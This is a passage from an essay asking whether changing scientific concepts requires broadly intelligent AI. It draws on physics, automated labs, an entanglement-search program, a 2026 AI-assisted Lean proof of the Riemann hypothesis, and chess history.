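where b is positive and a depends on the temperature. If a is positive, the energy is lowest when ψ is zero. If a is negative, it is lowest when |ψ|² = −a/b, so the metal becomes a superconductor when a changes sign. Ginzburg and Landau did this years before anyone had derived ψ from the behaviour of electrons. Their quantity was a new concept, and symmetry and simplicity are standards that a physics-only system could apply.

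Those standards may not work in other fields. Shalyt and colleagues warn that parts of chemistry and biology may have no simple underlying theory, because processes at different scales cannot be separated. If so, a physicist's taste for simple equations could mislead a biologist, and scientific judgement would be more specialised than the argument for breadth assumes.

Learning such judgement is the harder problem. AlphaZero learned to evaluate unfinished chess games by playing an enormous number to the end, but the history of science has few completed revolutions to learn from. Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. A physics-only system could also train in thousands of such worlds, though its judgement might not carry over to the real one.

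### Inventing new measurements

Lavoisier needed new equipment to compare the densities of different airs, and geologists needed magnetometers to find the stripes on the sea floor. Automated laboratories do much less. King defines a self-driving laboratory as one that selects, runs and analyses experiments "within a defined experimental domain". His robot Adam, which studied yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between rival hypotheses and updated their probabilities from the results. But people had chosen what it would measure, which was how well different strains grew.

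This is probably the best of the five reasons for thinking breadth is necessary. A new instrument may depend on materials, engineering and manual skill from outside the field it is built for, as the black-body cavity depended on work for the lighting industry. Robots also have poor manual skills. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun says no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training.

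A narrow program can nevertheless design an experiment that surprises experts. Champion describes a 2017 search program by Mario Krenn and colleagues that rearranged crystals, beam splitters and prisms to produce entangled light. In such light, measurements on separate photons are linked, and the dimension of the entanglement is roughly the number of distinguishable states. The researchers allowed the program two crystals and expected each to produce three-dimensional entanglement, for at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program found an arrangement with ten. The researchers worked out that the extra dimension came from the two crystals firing together, with the photons' paths overlapping so that it was impossible to tell which crystal a photon had come from. They called the idea "Entanglement by Path Identity" and used it in other experiments.

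Physicists already knew the technique from spectroscopy and imaging, but nobody had used it for this purpose. The program found it by search, without being given those fields to draw on, so its success also weakens the argument from analogy. But it could use only the components on its list. A physics-only system with an open vocabulary might be able to propose a new component, since instruments work by physical laws. Someone would still have to build it, but that is also true of instruments that theoretical physicists propose.

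### Persuading other scientists

A new concept changes a science only if other scientists adopt it, and persuading them may require understanding people. In mathematics, however, a computer can now check whether a proof is valid before anyone understands it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean code long, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) notes that no person has read the whole proof, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

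De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from. This seems too strict a requirement for believing the theorem, since the proof could be wrong only if several checking programs shared an unnoticed fault. The requirement is more convincing for a new concept, because mathematicians can't use an idea they can't extract from the code.

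No program can check a theory of the Earth in this way, but a physics-only system could propose a decisive test, like the one Lynn Sykes carried out on transform faults. People can do much of the remaining persuasion, just as Thomas Huxley did a good deal of the public arguing for Darwin. Poor persuasion can delay a change in science for decades, but it doesn't prevent someone from inventing the concept behind it. Gregor Mendel published his theory of hereditary factors in 1866 and convinced hardly anyone before he died.

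### Automating science and advancing it

The case for needing broad abilities is stronger when the five tasks are taken together than when they are taken separately. Fully automating science would require a machine to do all of them alone, from choosing a useful question to building the instrument and winning over critics, and that would take abilities close to general intelligence. But Champion argues that science can also advance through people and machines working together, in which case no single participant needs every ability.

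Two of her cases show how people can interpret what a narrow system has learned. In 2018 researchers trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. It scored 0.849, compared with 0.583 for existing theory, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking of locations gives 1. The researchers then studied its predictions and identified three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in them.

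In the other case, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a model to predict whether judges would detain defendants before trial, using more than 50,000 arrests in a North Carolina county. To find out what the model had learned from photographs, they generated pairs of artificial faces that were as similar as possible except for features that changed its prediction. They asked non-experts to describe the differences. The answers included "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", both of which made the model more likely to predict release. Previous research had not identified either feature as a factor in these decisions.

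Ludwig and Mullainathan chose non-experts so that expert knowledge would not add to what the model had found. Their result counts against Boge's suggestion that interpreting such discoveries might take geniuses. But the features the model found already had ordinary names, and an interpreter may be unable to name something less familiar, as happened with the extra variables in the double pendulum.

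Alpöge and Claude also divided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge combines his own taste and intuition with the model's power. McBurnett quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But Claude is a broad system, so we can't tell from the proof whether breadth was necessary. A better test would compare two similar models, one trained only on mathematics and the other on everything. The broad model might do better simply because there is more text to train it on. In that case, breadth would be a practical advantage of current training methods rather than a requirement for conceptual change.

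### The argument from ordinary people

Elon Musk reportedly objected that Hassabis's Einstein test sets the bar far above general human intelligence. Einstein was an extreme exception, so a machine that matched him would be superintelligent. This is a good objection to making the test a requirement for general intelligence, because nearly everyone would fail it.

General intelligence is not sufficient for changing the concepts of a science, because almost everyone has it and almost no one starts a scientific revolution. Even if Wolf is right that there are one or two paradigm shifts a year, and each has a single author, only about one person starts one for every 65 to 130 million births. Many people never have the training or the time, but most professional physicists have both and still don't start one.

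We can't tell from the human record whether changing concepts requires general intelligence, because there are no otherwise capable scientists who lack it to compare with those who have it. Everyone who has started a scientific revolution was generally intelligent, but so were nearly all the people who didn't. General intelligence may have been essential to these discoveries, or it may just be a trait that discoverers share with everyone else.

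### What the failed chess predictions imply

Before computers could play chess well, every champion had general intelligence, because every champion was a person. Hofstadter guessed that a champion machine would need it too. He was wrong, which shows that we can't learn what a task requires just by looking at the people who do it. But science may still differ from chess, because scientists often have to decide what to search for and how to score it. Deep Blue's engineers could replace much of a player's understanding with search because the rules were fixed and the program could score any position it reached.

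The Riemann hypothesis is closer to chess in this respect, because the goal had been fixed since 1859 and Lean could check whether a proof reached it. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that solving the problem would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Mathematicians have only begun to examine Alpöge's proof, but if they find neither in it, Tao will have made a mistake like Hofstadter's. Jonathan Keating, of the University of Oxford, told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many familiar ideas, but his first impression was that the new proof is quite different.

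The chess predictions also show the risk of treating a great discovery as proof of general intelligence. Anyone who had accepted Hofstadter's guess would have had to conclude in 1997 that Deep Blue was generally intelligent. A physics-only system that found general relativity would likewise pass Hassabis's test for general intelligence, even if it couldn't play chess.
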